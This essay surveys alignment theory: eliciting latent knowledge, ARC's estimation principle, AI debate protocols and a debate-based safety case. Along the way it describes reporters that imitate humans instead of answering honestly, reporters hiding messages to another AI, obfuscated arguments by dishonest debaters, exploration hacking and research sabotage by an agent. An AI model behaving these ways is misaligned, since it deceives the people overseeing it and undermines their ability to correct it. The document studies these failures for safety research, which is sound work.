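Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond by controlling the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the AI, the predictor, takes in a camera's view and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. People rate such videos, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and the system carries out the actions whose predicted video gets the best rating. Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might leave the camera showing a picture of the diamond after a thief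 has taken the real one.

To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick somewhere in its calculations. ARC therefore wants to add a "reporter", an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of finding a training method that makes the answers honest.

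The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. To see how this could fail, suppose the predictor reasons with one Bayes net and the people who label the training data reason with another. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones influence which. ARC describes two reporters that training might produce.

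The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator looks up where the diamond is. The human simulator ignores most of those variables and answers with what a person who saw the video and the actions would believe. The two reporters agree whenever people are right, which includes every training example if the labels are correct, but disagree when someone fools the camera in a way that people wouldn't notice. If the labels contain mistakes, the human simulator does better in training because it makes the same mistakes.

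Training that favours simple programs may not favour the direct translator. ARC tested this idea on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell, while people see only how many cells are alive in each large block and think in terms of moving objects. The direct translator needs a cell-by-cell description of each object, whose length grows in proportion to the object's size. The human simulator needs only a description of how the objects behave, which grows more slowly with size. If the objects are big enough, the human simulator may be the simpler program.

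### Builder and breaker

ARC searches for a better training method by playing a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a method, and the breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail. The builder says what the reporter should do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that training could produce instead. The builder may object that the world is inconsistent or that training would not produce the bad reporter. If the objection succeeds, the breaker has to find another world; otherwise, the builder needs another method.

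In one round, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer would contradict the operator's label in training. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more careful observer, who checks all hundred. This reporter would pass the training but miss an attack that relies on physics nobody knows.

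The builder then gives people AI assistants to help them learn the missing physics. The breaker replies that training a network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than any process people can follow, and ARC wants a method that takes only slightly more resources than ordinary training. Finally, the builder has people adopt the best predictive model directly. But that model may have no variable that corresponds to "diamond", so people could not use it to label anything. ARC calls this an ontology mismatch.

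A story of this kind can refute a proposal because the proposal has to work in every possible world. The breaker's world can be unlikely, but the model in it must clearly give a bad answer "despite knowing better". Christiano and colleagues therefore require the breaker to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong and that it knows the answer is wrong. This is easy to judge in the case of a missing diamond.

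The builder has no comparable way to win. ARC's stated goal is a training method for which it can't think of any counterexample, despite trying hard. Whether a method meets that goal depends on who has tried to break it and for how long, and someone could still think of a counterexample later. Certifying a method would require a proof that it works in every world the breaker may choose. Such a proof requires definitions of those worlds and of what a model knows, which ARC did not supply.

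### The prize

ARC's contest avoided this difficulty by asking for less than a solution. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered prizes of $5,000 for methods that survived every counterexample published so far. A method that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC reserved the right to post more counterexamples during the contest, which later entries would have to handle.

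In the first round of its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, according to *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. *ELK prize results* reports that ARC received 197 proposals in all and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. Nobody won the $50,000 prize. ARC had already considered most of the approaches, and about 90 per cent of the entries fell into a few families.

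| Idea for favouring the direct translator | How a bad reporter gets round it |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | It uses the state as a source of random numbers and invents a story that fits the video |
| Penalize reporters that are useful for predicting people | It contains a human simulator so scrambled that nobody can reuse it |
| Reward reporters whose answers help another AI | It hides messages to that AI in its answers |
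| Penalize sudden changes in the answers when the predictor's state changes slightly | The state itself may work that way, as when adding "not" reverses a sentence |
| Limit how much of the predictor's state the reporter reads | What people will believe may depend on fewer variables than the truth does |
| Train a series of reporters for ever stronger predictors | A predictor may develop an entirely new way of predicting, for which a human simulator is simpler |

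ARC's treatment of hidden messages shows how much depended on its judgement. A reporter can easily send messages through its choice of words, and ARC thought this was almost always possible. A proposal that failed for this reason got only an honorable mention. Some contestants blocked the simple version by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. The breaker then had to assume that the reporter could put its messages into claims about things nobody observes, such as events on the dark side of the Moon. ARC regarded this as a substantial extra assumption about the world and awarded prizes to these proposals. The distinction was worth at least $4,000 to a contestant. ARC acknowledged making many "fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

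Contestants could not always apply the standard themselves. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *prizes for elk proposals*, someone sketched two proposals that ARC believed its existing counterexamples covered, and asked ARC why they did not qualify.

The contest rewarded a form of partial progress, since each winning entry forced the breaker to assume something new. But nobody knew how many new assumptions the breaker could still make, so the winning entries gave little indication of how far away a solution was.

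### What the model "knows"

The most basic criticism of ELK is that it depends on what the model knows, which nobody had defined. The goal in ARC's problem statement is to modify an ordinary model so that it can also answer questions. The modified model must need a similar amount of computation and perform about as well on the original task, and both requirements are measurable. It must also never give an answer that it "unambiguously 'knows'" is worse than another, but there is no measurement for this.

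ARC instead listed signs that a model knows the answer to a question. The question should concern something in the outside world with observable effects, and the model should be able to predict how people talk about it. Some feature of the model's computation should reliably track the fact in question, and that feature should improve the model's predictions. ARC considers these signs together strong evidence that the model knows the answer, but not a definition of knowing it, and ARC doesn't know how to test for them in an arbitrary network.

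Some cases would be hard to judge even with full access to the model. Suppose an AI understands viruses, while the people questioning it believe that bad air, or miasma, causes flu. If ten guests at a party fall ill, can the AI honestly say that miasma was present? ARC thinks the answer should probably be yes if they have flu and no if someone poisoned them. But it excludes such cases from the problem because the human concept of miasma is too vague for any answer to be clearly wrong.

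Christiano and colleagues gave several reasons for working this way. Every method they knew of failed in a case where nobody would dispute what the model knew, so a definition would not have changed any verdict. They could test many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment. They tried to use only stories they could make precise if challenged, much as a mathematician leaves out steps anyone could fill in. They also thought it was hard to say what a definition should achieve before a particular case required one.

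These are good reasons for a team that mainly looks for flaws. They are less helpful to a theorist who wants to prove that some method works or that none can. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent, but no theorist could have settled the question without a definition of a solution.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, set out to supply the missing definitions. They represent the world as a graph of random variables and give the AI its own model A of that world. Asked about a variable Y, the AI gives an honest answer y if

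Pr_A(Y = y | what the AI observes) ≥ Pr_A(Y = ŷ | what the AI observes)

for every other possible answer ŷ. An answer is truthful if Y really equals y. An AI that puts the chance of sunshine at 70 per cent is therefore honest if it answers "sunny", even if the sky turns out to be grey.

These definitions make it possible to prove something about a whole class of training methods at once. Suppose the people or programs evaluating the answers make no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. If the training method doesn't distinguish between AIs that perform optimally in training, it may produce one that predicts the evaluators' verdict instead of answering honestly. If the evaluators do make mistakes in training, and the AI can learn the pattern of those mistakes, every AI that performs optimally in training will predict the verdict instead of answering honestly.

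The argument is much like the first round of ARC's game, in which two reporters behaved identically in training. But the theorem also shows that a successful method must have some reason to prefer one of two AIs that do equally well. ARC had suspected this when it advised contestants that better data would probably not be enough and that they would need to look inside the model. The theorem doesn't show that ordinary training fails, since ordinary training may already favour some networks over others that score the same.

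Friedl and colleagues achieve this exactness by assuming that the AI and the people questioning it use the same variables. This removes the ontology mismatch that ARC had come to see as the crucial part of the problem. They acknowledge this, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that has no counterpart in one's own model of the world.

### Three one-in-a-million events

In 2025 ARC reorganized its research around the measurable goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does. To illustrate why this might be possible, Neyman and colleagues describe a program that labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Suppose we can tell from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, and each holds with probability one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then (10⁻⁶)³ = 10⁻¹⁸, so observing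 one by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about a million runs each, or three million in total.

Three million runs give only a rough estimate, because each condition occurs about once. With 100 million runs for each condition, the three estimates would typically be within about 10 per cent of the true values. Wrongly assuming that the conditions are independent could cause a much larger error. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate.

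The matching sampling principle is ARC's general version of this idea. An architecture M is the layout of a network without its weights θ. In the first draft, for every M there is an estimator G, such that for every θ there is an explanation π, at most a constant times as long as θ, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

- G(θ, π, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the time for one run of the network;
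- (G(θ, π, ε) − E[M_θ(x)])² ≤ ε²·Var[M_θ(x)], where x is a random input;
- G is "mechanistic".

The two bounds describe what sampling achieves with 1/ε² runs. If ε is 0.01, G gets about as much time as 10,000 runs take, and its squared error may be at most one ten-thousandth of the variance of a single run.

ARC requires G only to match sampling because on some networks G can't do much better. For example, a circuit might read 100 bits while its output depends on just ten of them, with no further pattern. Its average output is the average of 1,024 unpredictable values. The explanation can show that the other 90 bits don't matter, but G still has to compute the values. If it has time for only 512 of them, it will do slightly better than sampling at best. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network would easily beat sampling on trained networks, which have much more structure.

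### An explanation that states the answer

The draft has a flaw that Neyman and colleagues point out themselves. The explanation π can state the network's average output, and G can output that number. If the network reads n bits and outputs 0 or 1, the average is a whole number divided by 2ⁿ, so n + 1 bits are enough to write it exactly. Most networks have far more weights than input bits, so this π is well within the permitted length. G then meets both bounds for every ε, and we learn nothing else about the network.

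ARC's repair is to split the input into a context c and a remainder x. G receives a random c and has to estimate the average over x for that particular c. The error bound becomes

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x[M_θ(c, x)]].

Since π cannot depend on c, it would have to list an answer for every possible context. That is about 10³⁰ answers if c has 100 bits. If c has only ten bits, π can hold all 1,024 answers when the network is large enough. But the principle covers every architecture, so listing answers, which works only for short contexts, doesn't prove it.

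The bound applies to the average over c because requiring it for every c would be unreasonable. For example, c could be the code of a program that M runs on x. G would then have to estimate the average output of any program, using an explanation written before the program was known.

G also has to accept π without checking it, unlike the verifier in the no-coincidence conjecture. Suppose someone tries many random settings of the weights and keeps the one with the most unusual average. That average has no structural explanation, so π can be no more than an assertion that these weights are unlucky. ARC considers this acceptable. For G to check such claims, its time limit would have to increase by a factor equal to the length of θ. For a network with a million weights, that is at least a millionfold increase, which ARC doubts would be practical.

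### Explanations that someone can find

In this form, the principle guarantees only that a good explanation exists. ARC also has a "train and explain" version, which requires a way to find it. Let T be a training algorithm that turns a random seed s into weights θ. The seed fixes all the randomness in training, such as the initial weights and the choice of data at each step. For every T there must be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same seed into an explanation π, and E's running time must be at most a constant multiple of T's. The error bound now applies to the average over seeds as well as contexts.

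E therefore has access to the whole training run, including any steps that obfuscate the network. Under the no-coincidence conjecture, by contrast, an explanation counts even if only the obfuscator has it.

If E takes as long as T, training requires twice the compute, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe. But the formal statement permits any constant factor, so an E that took a thousand times as long as T would also satisfy it. Because the statement averages over seeds, it also permits a very bad estimate on a rare training run.

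The original version is the special case in which T and E both have unlimited time. T can then choose the worst possible weights, and E can find the most helpful explanation.

### The undefined word

Sampling meets the time and error bounds without an explanation, if we average over its random choices. It would be enough to prove the principle if G did not have to be mechanistic, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

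Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces a network's average output from the network's structure. Suppose that a simple argument suggests an average of 0, but the estimator G runs the network on 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampler would estimate 1. A mechanistic G would estimate 100/2ⁿ, because it has no structural reason to change the estimate for the inputs it hasn't run. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that there is a short explanation of why, but a mechanistic G can't estimate 1 until it has that explanation.

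Neyman and colleagues suggest checking whether an algorithm avoids random and pseudorandom sampling, but they warn that this rule of thumb is not entirely correct. For example, the White-Box contestants who used 66,048 fixed directions chose them without randomness but still assumed that the network behaves similarly elsewhere.

Under Winer's stricter rule, a mechanistic estimator may never assume that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour "for any object", including parts of the network. For example, if two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator may not assume that they are correlated in general. Winer also associates "mechanistic" with breaking a network into simple pieces that "can't conspire against you", but warns that readers won't come away with a complete sense of the concept.

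Neyman and colleagues reply that ARC's opinions about what counts as mechanistic are strong enough to make the statement "formal enough to guide our research". Their results from 2025 support this. In one solved case, G receives k random directions in n dimensions and estimates the probability that a further random direction makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with all of them, which is equivalent to asking how often a random one-layer ReLU network outputs only zeros. ARC's algorithm processes the directions one at a time and keeps a polynomial that approximates the condition for the directions processed so far. The polynomial's degree d is the largest whole number for which n^d ≤ 1/ε², so d is 2 if n = 100 and ε = 0.01. The algorithm then calculates the polynomial's average exactly. It never extrapolates from examples, so it is mechanistic by any of ARC's descriptions.

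Winer would like to divide architectures among academics outside ARC, with one extending the work to transformers, for example, and another to Turing machines. They could check an estimator's time and error themselves, but in an unclear case they would have to ask ARC whether it was mechanistic. That may be a minor inconvenience for someone who has found an estimator, but it is a serious obstacle for someone who suspects that none exists, because a proof would have to cover every mechanistic algorithm, including those nobody has thought of.

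### Properties of a usable criterion

A theorist needs to be able to check an answer without consulting whoever posed the problem. For the matching sampling principle, this could sometimes be achieved by dropping the word "mechanistic" and requiring an error lower than ordinary sampling can reach in the time allowed. Wu and colleagues' theorem on wide random networks has this form, as did the scoring of ARC's public contest. This works only where a method can beat sampling by a wide margin, so it would not work for the circuit with 1,024 unpredictable values. An unexpectedly good sampling method might also meet the requirement without explaining anything.

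A criterion should also be hard to satisfy trivially, as the failed drafts of both ARC principles showed. For ELK, a model that has learned very little would pass trivially because it has almost no knowledge to leave unreported. ARC excludes this case by requiring the modified model to perform about as well as the original on its main task.

The criterion should also allow for a negative answer. In ELK, a counterexample rules out one method or family of methods, but no number of counterexamples would show that the problem is unsolvable. Friedl and colleagues needed formal definitions before they could rule out a whole class. For the matching sampling principle, an estimator for a particular architecture is often easy to recognise, but a proof that none exists would need a definition of "mechanistic". The disproof of the strengthened principle doesn't settle the matter, because the weaker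 principle could still be true.

The matching sampling principle improves on ELK most in how it handles partial progress, because it can be solved for one architecture at a time, with separate bounds on time and error for each. The hardest case is a universal Turing machine, which treats θ as the code of a program and runs it. Any other architecture can be rewritten as such a program with only a constant amount of extra code, so an estimator for this case would give one for all the others. ARC also offered a prize for a separate, exact problem about completing matrices.

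But a list of solved cases can make a problem look closer to solved than it is. The random cases need no explanation π. The first case that needs one is a two-layer network whose second layer can have any weights, including trained ones. Neyman and colleagues no longer expect cumulant propagation to work there, because the cumulants it drops may be the largest. They found a way to put the information they need into π if the hidden layer is wide enough, but in 2025 they were still looking for an efficient way to turn that information into an estimate.

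## Connecting a theorem to the safety concern

Solving a precisely stated alignment problem makes an AI system safer only if certain assumptions hold about the people who judge the system, how its training works and where it runs. Debate is a good example because theorists have proved a series of theorems about it since 2018. Each later theorem removed an unrealistic assumption and introduced a new one.

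### Two debaters and a judge

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Both answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which said the most true and useful things. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday, and one system, Alice, says Alaska while the other, Bob, says Bali. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge can weigh these points without having thought of them.

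The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treated that as an empirical question, but they proved a result about an idealized version in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm. This judge can solve the problems in P on its own and those in NP by checking one debater's explanation. If Bob may reply, Alice needs an argument that survives every possible reply, so the judge can settle harder questions. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

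For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 19 primes below 64, with 11 below 32 and 8 above. There are actually 18, and Bob challenges the 8. Alice then splits the range from 32 to 63 and claims four primes in each half. Bob challenges the upper half, which has only three. After six rounds, they disagree about a single number, such as 57, and the judge can check whether it is prime. For numbers of up to 300 bits, the debate takes 300 rounds, while a judge working alone would have to check about 10⁹⁰ numbers.

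The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the example, Bob has to know which half Alice has miscounted. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for n-bit numbers, or about 10⁴⁵ steps if n is 300. They called their complexity results "analogies only" and did not expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

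### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that when people played the debate game with physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated-arguments problem.

A small example uses the number 91. If p is an odd prime, 2^(p−1) always leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. But 2⁹⁰ leaves remainder 64 when divided by 91, so 91 is not prime, though this test doesn't reveal a factor. Suppose Alice nevertheless argues that 91 is prime by claiming that it has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. Together these claims would be enough, since every composite number below 100 has a factor from 2 to 9. Bob knows that one of them is false.

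If the number is 91, Bob soon finds the factor 7. If it is RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, he can still run a fast test to show that it is composite, but he cannot find a factor. He has to guess which of Alice's claims to challenge, and she then splits that claim's range again. He will almost certainly end up challenging a true claim and lose the debate, even though both sides know the number is composite.

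Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to fool a judge, because the judge might realize that it is much easier to prove a number composite than to factor it. They had more trouble with the physics arguments. There the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected so many false assumptions that almost anything follows. Honest arguments were also long, and an error in any step could undermine them. In the ones Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the two sides' largest disagreement about a final step was between roughly 100 and 96 per cent.

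This is consistent with the 2018 theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power could factor RSA-2048. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, where every "yes" answer has a short proof that a randomized algorithm can check quickly. Theorists generally believe that MA is much smaller than PSPACE.

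### Honest debaters with modest computing power

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) required that an honest debater always have a winning strategy that runs in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited time, and that the judge run faster still. They modelled human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers any question in one step, and aimed to consult it as little as possible.

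In their simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of her reasoning, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. An honest Alice has to do little more than solve the problem, and an honest Bob can find any error by reading through the steps. The number of questions for the human judge stays constant, even if the reasoning has a million steps.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so another version of the protocol uses probabilities. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps college students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that 75 per cent of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if close to 75 per cent of them call the study flawed.

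Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if every oracle probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than Kδ, for some constant K. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². In a computation of a million steps, K can be as large as about a million, but the protocol no longer saves any human judgements once K reaches about a thousand. Even for K = 1, the published protocol has the judge draw about 20 million samples of human opinion on the disputed step, though the constants differ in a version the team checked in Lean.

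The theorem covers problems in MA, with human judgement as the oracle, as long as K is small enough. The honest debaters are efficient, but Alice must write out an argument that people could in principle check in full. For a programmer, this would mean documenting every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that very capable systems may perform useful computations for which no such argument of reasonable length exists. They also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately.

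### A debater who only gives probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the efficiency of a debate that follows only one line of argument. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob, the estimator, now only assigns them probabilities instead of having to find the false one. Alice then has to choose a subclaim and say whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

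Suppose Alice divides the possible factors of the 617-digit number into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Bob replies that exactly one of these claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives each claim a 90 per cent chance of being true, but gives the conclusion that the number is prime no chance.

Suppose for simplicity that the truth about the chosen range is then revealed, and Alice's reward is the difference between the truth (1 or 0) and Bob's 0.9. If she says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Her average reward is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying 0.9 is too high also averages 0. She could average more than 0 only if she knew where the factor was, and then the argument would no longer be obfuscated.

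In a longer debate, Alice earns rewards in each round by predicting inconsistencies between Bob's latest probabilities and his earlier ones. A human judge settles the last round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that needs only a limited factor more computation than hers and gives probabilities that, on average, look almost as good to her as the true ones. A dishonest Alice therefore can't win on average, even with an obfuscated argument.

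That factor includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This is 64 if q is 2 but about a billion if q is 10. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, and computing them would take exponential time. So the theorem shows that a good Bob exists, but not that training would find him.

### The price is stability

A dishonest Bob can now reject an honest Alice's true conclusion with almost no penalty. Suppose her argument has 10,000 steps, all correct, and the conclusion needs every one of them. Bob can say that exactly one step is wrong and that he doesn't know which, so each has a 99.99 per cent chance of being right. Alice knows that his probabilities are too low, but she gains only 0.0001 by saying so.

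The 2025 theorem excludes such arguments by requiring stability. A step in the argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. If a conclusion needs all of q subclaims to be true, ρ is q, because in the worst case the errors never overlap.

ρ can be much smaller when a conclusion rests on a majority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. The majority disappears only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, are wrong. If each favourable study is wrong with probability ε, this happens with probability at most 4ε, so ρ is 4.

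A low ρ also reduces the number of debates needed for training. If Bob chose subclaims at random in an ordinary debate with ten subclaims per round and six rounds, he would find a single flaw about once in a million debates. With prover-estimator debate, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ⁶, which is 64 if ρ is 2. ρ is 2 when the majority of ten pieces of evidence decides a claim and all ten agree.

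The protocol needs stability to be useful, but not to be safe. Without stability, it may reject a true conclusion, but an honest Bob can still defeat a false one. This is a good way for an assumption to fail. Still, requiring stability may exclude a lot, since most mathematical proofs need every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for the rest.

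The definition of stability was wrong at first. An early version used conditional probabilities (each answer's probability given other answers), which led to an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who then became co-authors, found the error and fixed it by using the separate probability of each answer. UK AISI's problem list *Computational Complexity Theory* had asked whether the old definition was the right one. The statement was exact enough for outsiders to show that the definition was wrong.

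### What the theorems verify

Aaronson thought that formally stating "this AI will do what I want", as IP = PSPACE requires, might be 90 per cent of the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues noted in 2023 that IP = PSPACE is false in general when the computation can consult a black box. A verifier who relies on human judgement therefore can't simply use that theorem. To get round this, they had two provers compete, while *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single prover for the same kind of computation.

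The debate theorems are about verifying that an AI's answer matches the result of some long procedure in which people judge individual steps, so they don't need a definition of good behaviour. In the caffeine example, the procedure is the researcher's plan for reviewing the studies. The raters decide whether a study is good, so nobody has to define that mathematically.

This gives the theorist an exact statement, but someone still has to show that the procedure reaches the right answer. If most raters share a misconception about statistics, a perfect debate will reproduce it. The theorems show how to get the result of a great deal of human judgement while using only a little, but not that the judgement is good. Aaronson's missing 90 per cent now lies mostly in showing that the judgement is good and in working out what training produces.

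### AISI's map of the argument

The arguments that UK AISI writes out to find such gaps are called safety cases, and each sets out the evidence that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Theory's part in them is the asymptotic guarantee. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, presents this as a middle way between relying only on tests and proving that a model obeys its specification on every input. Researchers prove that every equilibrium of the training game is safe, then look for evidence that training has reached one. (In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its own strategy.)

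*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. It runs for, say, 12 hours, does work that would take people one or two weeks, and sends out something like a research paper, after which developers reset the data centre. They ask the agent only about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgements, so the argument doesn't need a formal account of everything people want.

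The sketch has four main claims: that training has taught the agent to play the debate game well, that good play means mostly correct answers, that this will remain true in use, and that the remaining errors can't cause a disaster. The table divides these claims into premises. M stands for an imaginary debate that follows every possible line of argument and has simulated human judges decide each one.

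| Premise | Proposed support |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium | Proof |
| Training has levelled off | Training records and a check that outputs look reasonable |
| It has levelled off at the right equilibrium | Weak evidence from game theory, plus guarantees that nobody yet knows how to get |
| At equilibrium, answers match those of M, apart from small errors | Proof |
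| The structure of M leads to true answers | Theoretical arguments |
| Human judges have limited systematic errors | Trial debates with people |
| The simulated judges match real ones | Tests of the judge model's ability to scheme |
| Small errors don't change M's answers | None yet |
| The error rate stays low in use | Continued training, with checks that it works as planned |
| The remaining errors can't add up to serious sabotage | Analysis of possible attacks and a calculation |

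Proofs would settle only two of these ten premises. The count depends on how one divides the argument, but it supports Aaronson's view that most of the problem lies outside the theorems.

The third premise is where a theorist might most easily assume too much. A model can stop improving because it has reached the equilibrium or because it avoids trying certain strategies, so that training never reinforces them. Researchers call the second case exploration hacking. For example, Bob might never use a strong counterargument that he would prefer people not to know about. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, such as training Bob further while Alice stays fixed and checking whether her reward falls. They do not yet know how to get a robust guarantee.

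The last premise shows why it matters how errors are distributed. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, one in a thousand is bad on average, and sabotage needs ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. But an agent that took ten bad actions in a tenth of its runs, and none in the others, would have the same average. So the average alone shows only that the chance is at most one in ten. Buhl and colleagues reset the data centre so that errors can't accumulate from run to run, but they acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

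They do not claim that the argument is strong with current techniques. It also applies only where a few errors can do limited harm, which probably excludes the most dangerous systems. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that alignment safety cases have departed from the practice of the industries that developed the method. In those industries, engineers use a safety case to think about hazards throughout a system's life, while alignment researchers have mostly used it to justify deployment once a system exists.

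Even an incomplete map helps people choose problems. UK AISI warns that when researchers can't tell which problems matter most, they concentrate on those that are theoretically appealing or empirically tractable and neglect others that the whole argument needs. A theorist could easily spend years improving the two proofs in the table. The list of problems for complexity theorists is meant to prevent this by giving a reason why each group matters. One group concerns whether several pieces of evidence are independent. An AI could offer ten studies that all depend on the same faulty data, and a judge who treated them as independent would be far too confident.

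### When a proof misses the attack

Cryptographers have argued about the same gap for two decades. In *Another Look at "Provable Security"*, Koblitz and Menezes (2007) examined several typical security proofs and found that some conclusions deserved less confidence than their formal language suggested. They argued that the theorem-proof style of mathematics is often of limited relevance in cryptography and frequently leads to confusing papers. In *Another Look at Security Definitions* (2011), they found that even elegant definitions leave out many types of attack.

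Padding in SSL/TLS, the protocols that protect web traffic, is a good example, which Koblitz and Menezes list under inadequate definitions in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*. Some encryption methods work on blocks of fixed length, so the sender has to fill up the last block with padding. If a server responds differently when the padding is wrong, an attacker can repeatedly alter an encrypted message, send it to the server and use the responses to work out the message one byte at a time. This doesn't require breaking the encryption method itself. A proof can be correct and still miss this attack if its model doesn't include the server's error messages. Lipton (2010) makes the general point in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* that provably secure systems can be broken and have been.

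Many cryptographers disagreed strongly. Goldreich (2006), in *On Post-Modern Cryptography*, called the claims of Koblitz and Menezes "utterly wrong" and blamed them on philosophical errors and misconceptions about the field's research. He began with an engineer's remark that a lasting building needs foundations, even if a cabin doesn't. He also thought their paper was not the kind of technical contribution the *Journal of Cryptology* publishes, and later wrote that the editor-in-chief had to add a preface describing it as a position paper. When Koblitz repeated the criticism in a magazine for mathematicians, Boaz Barak, Jonathan Katz and Hugo Krawczyk wrote letters in reply, as *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography* (2007) records. Aaronson (2007), in *My take on the Koblitz affair*, joked that computer scientists should feel honoured to receive the contempt mathematicians once reserved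 for physicists.

Koblitz and Menezes are right that the word "proof" can make people trust a system too much, and the padding attack is an example. But the attack also supports using explicit models, because cryptographers could see exactly what the model lacked and later wrote definitions in which the attacker sees the error messages. An informal argument that the system was secure would have been harder to correct.

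The 2018 theorem about debate is a close parallel. It was correct but left out limits on the debaters' computing power, and Barnes and Christiano found out how much that mattered by watching people debate. Cryptographers, however, have many real attackers testing their protocols and can usually replace one that breaks. With AI systems much more capable than today's, people might discover what a theorem left out only when it was too late to correct the system. Alignment researchers therefore have more reason to test the premises that connect a theorem to real systems before anyone relies on it.

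### Signs that a problem is faithful

A theorem is easier to connect to the safety concern if researchers can test its assumptions on existing systems. AISI proposes testing stability by making small changes to a debate's intermediate answers and measuring how often the conclusion changes. It would also like a collection of examples showing whether obfuscated arguments arise in debates between AIs as predicted. Neither test would settle what happens with far more capable models, but a protocol that is already unstable on ordinary questions would be a poor basis for a safety case.

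The consequences of a failed assumption also matter. If stability fails in prover-estimator debate, the usual result is that the protocol rejects a true answer. If human judges make systematic errors, training can reward false answers, and the debate may not reveal the problem. AISI asks for protocols in which the estimator can block questions that exploit such errors. Finding one would address a more dangerous failure than relaxing the stability condition would, even if the mathematics were less elegant.

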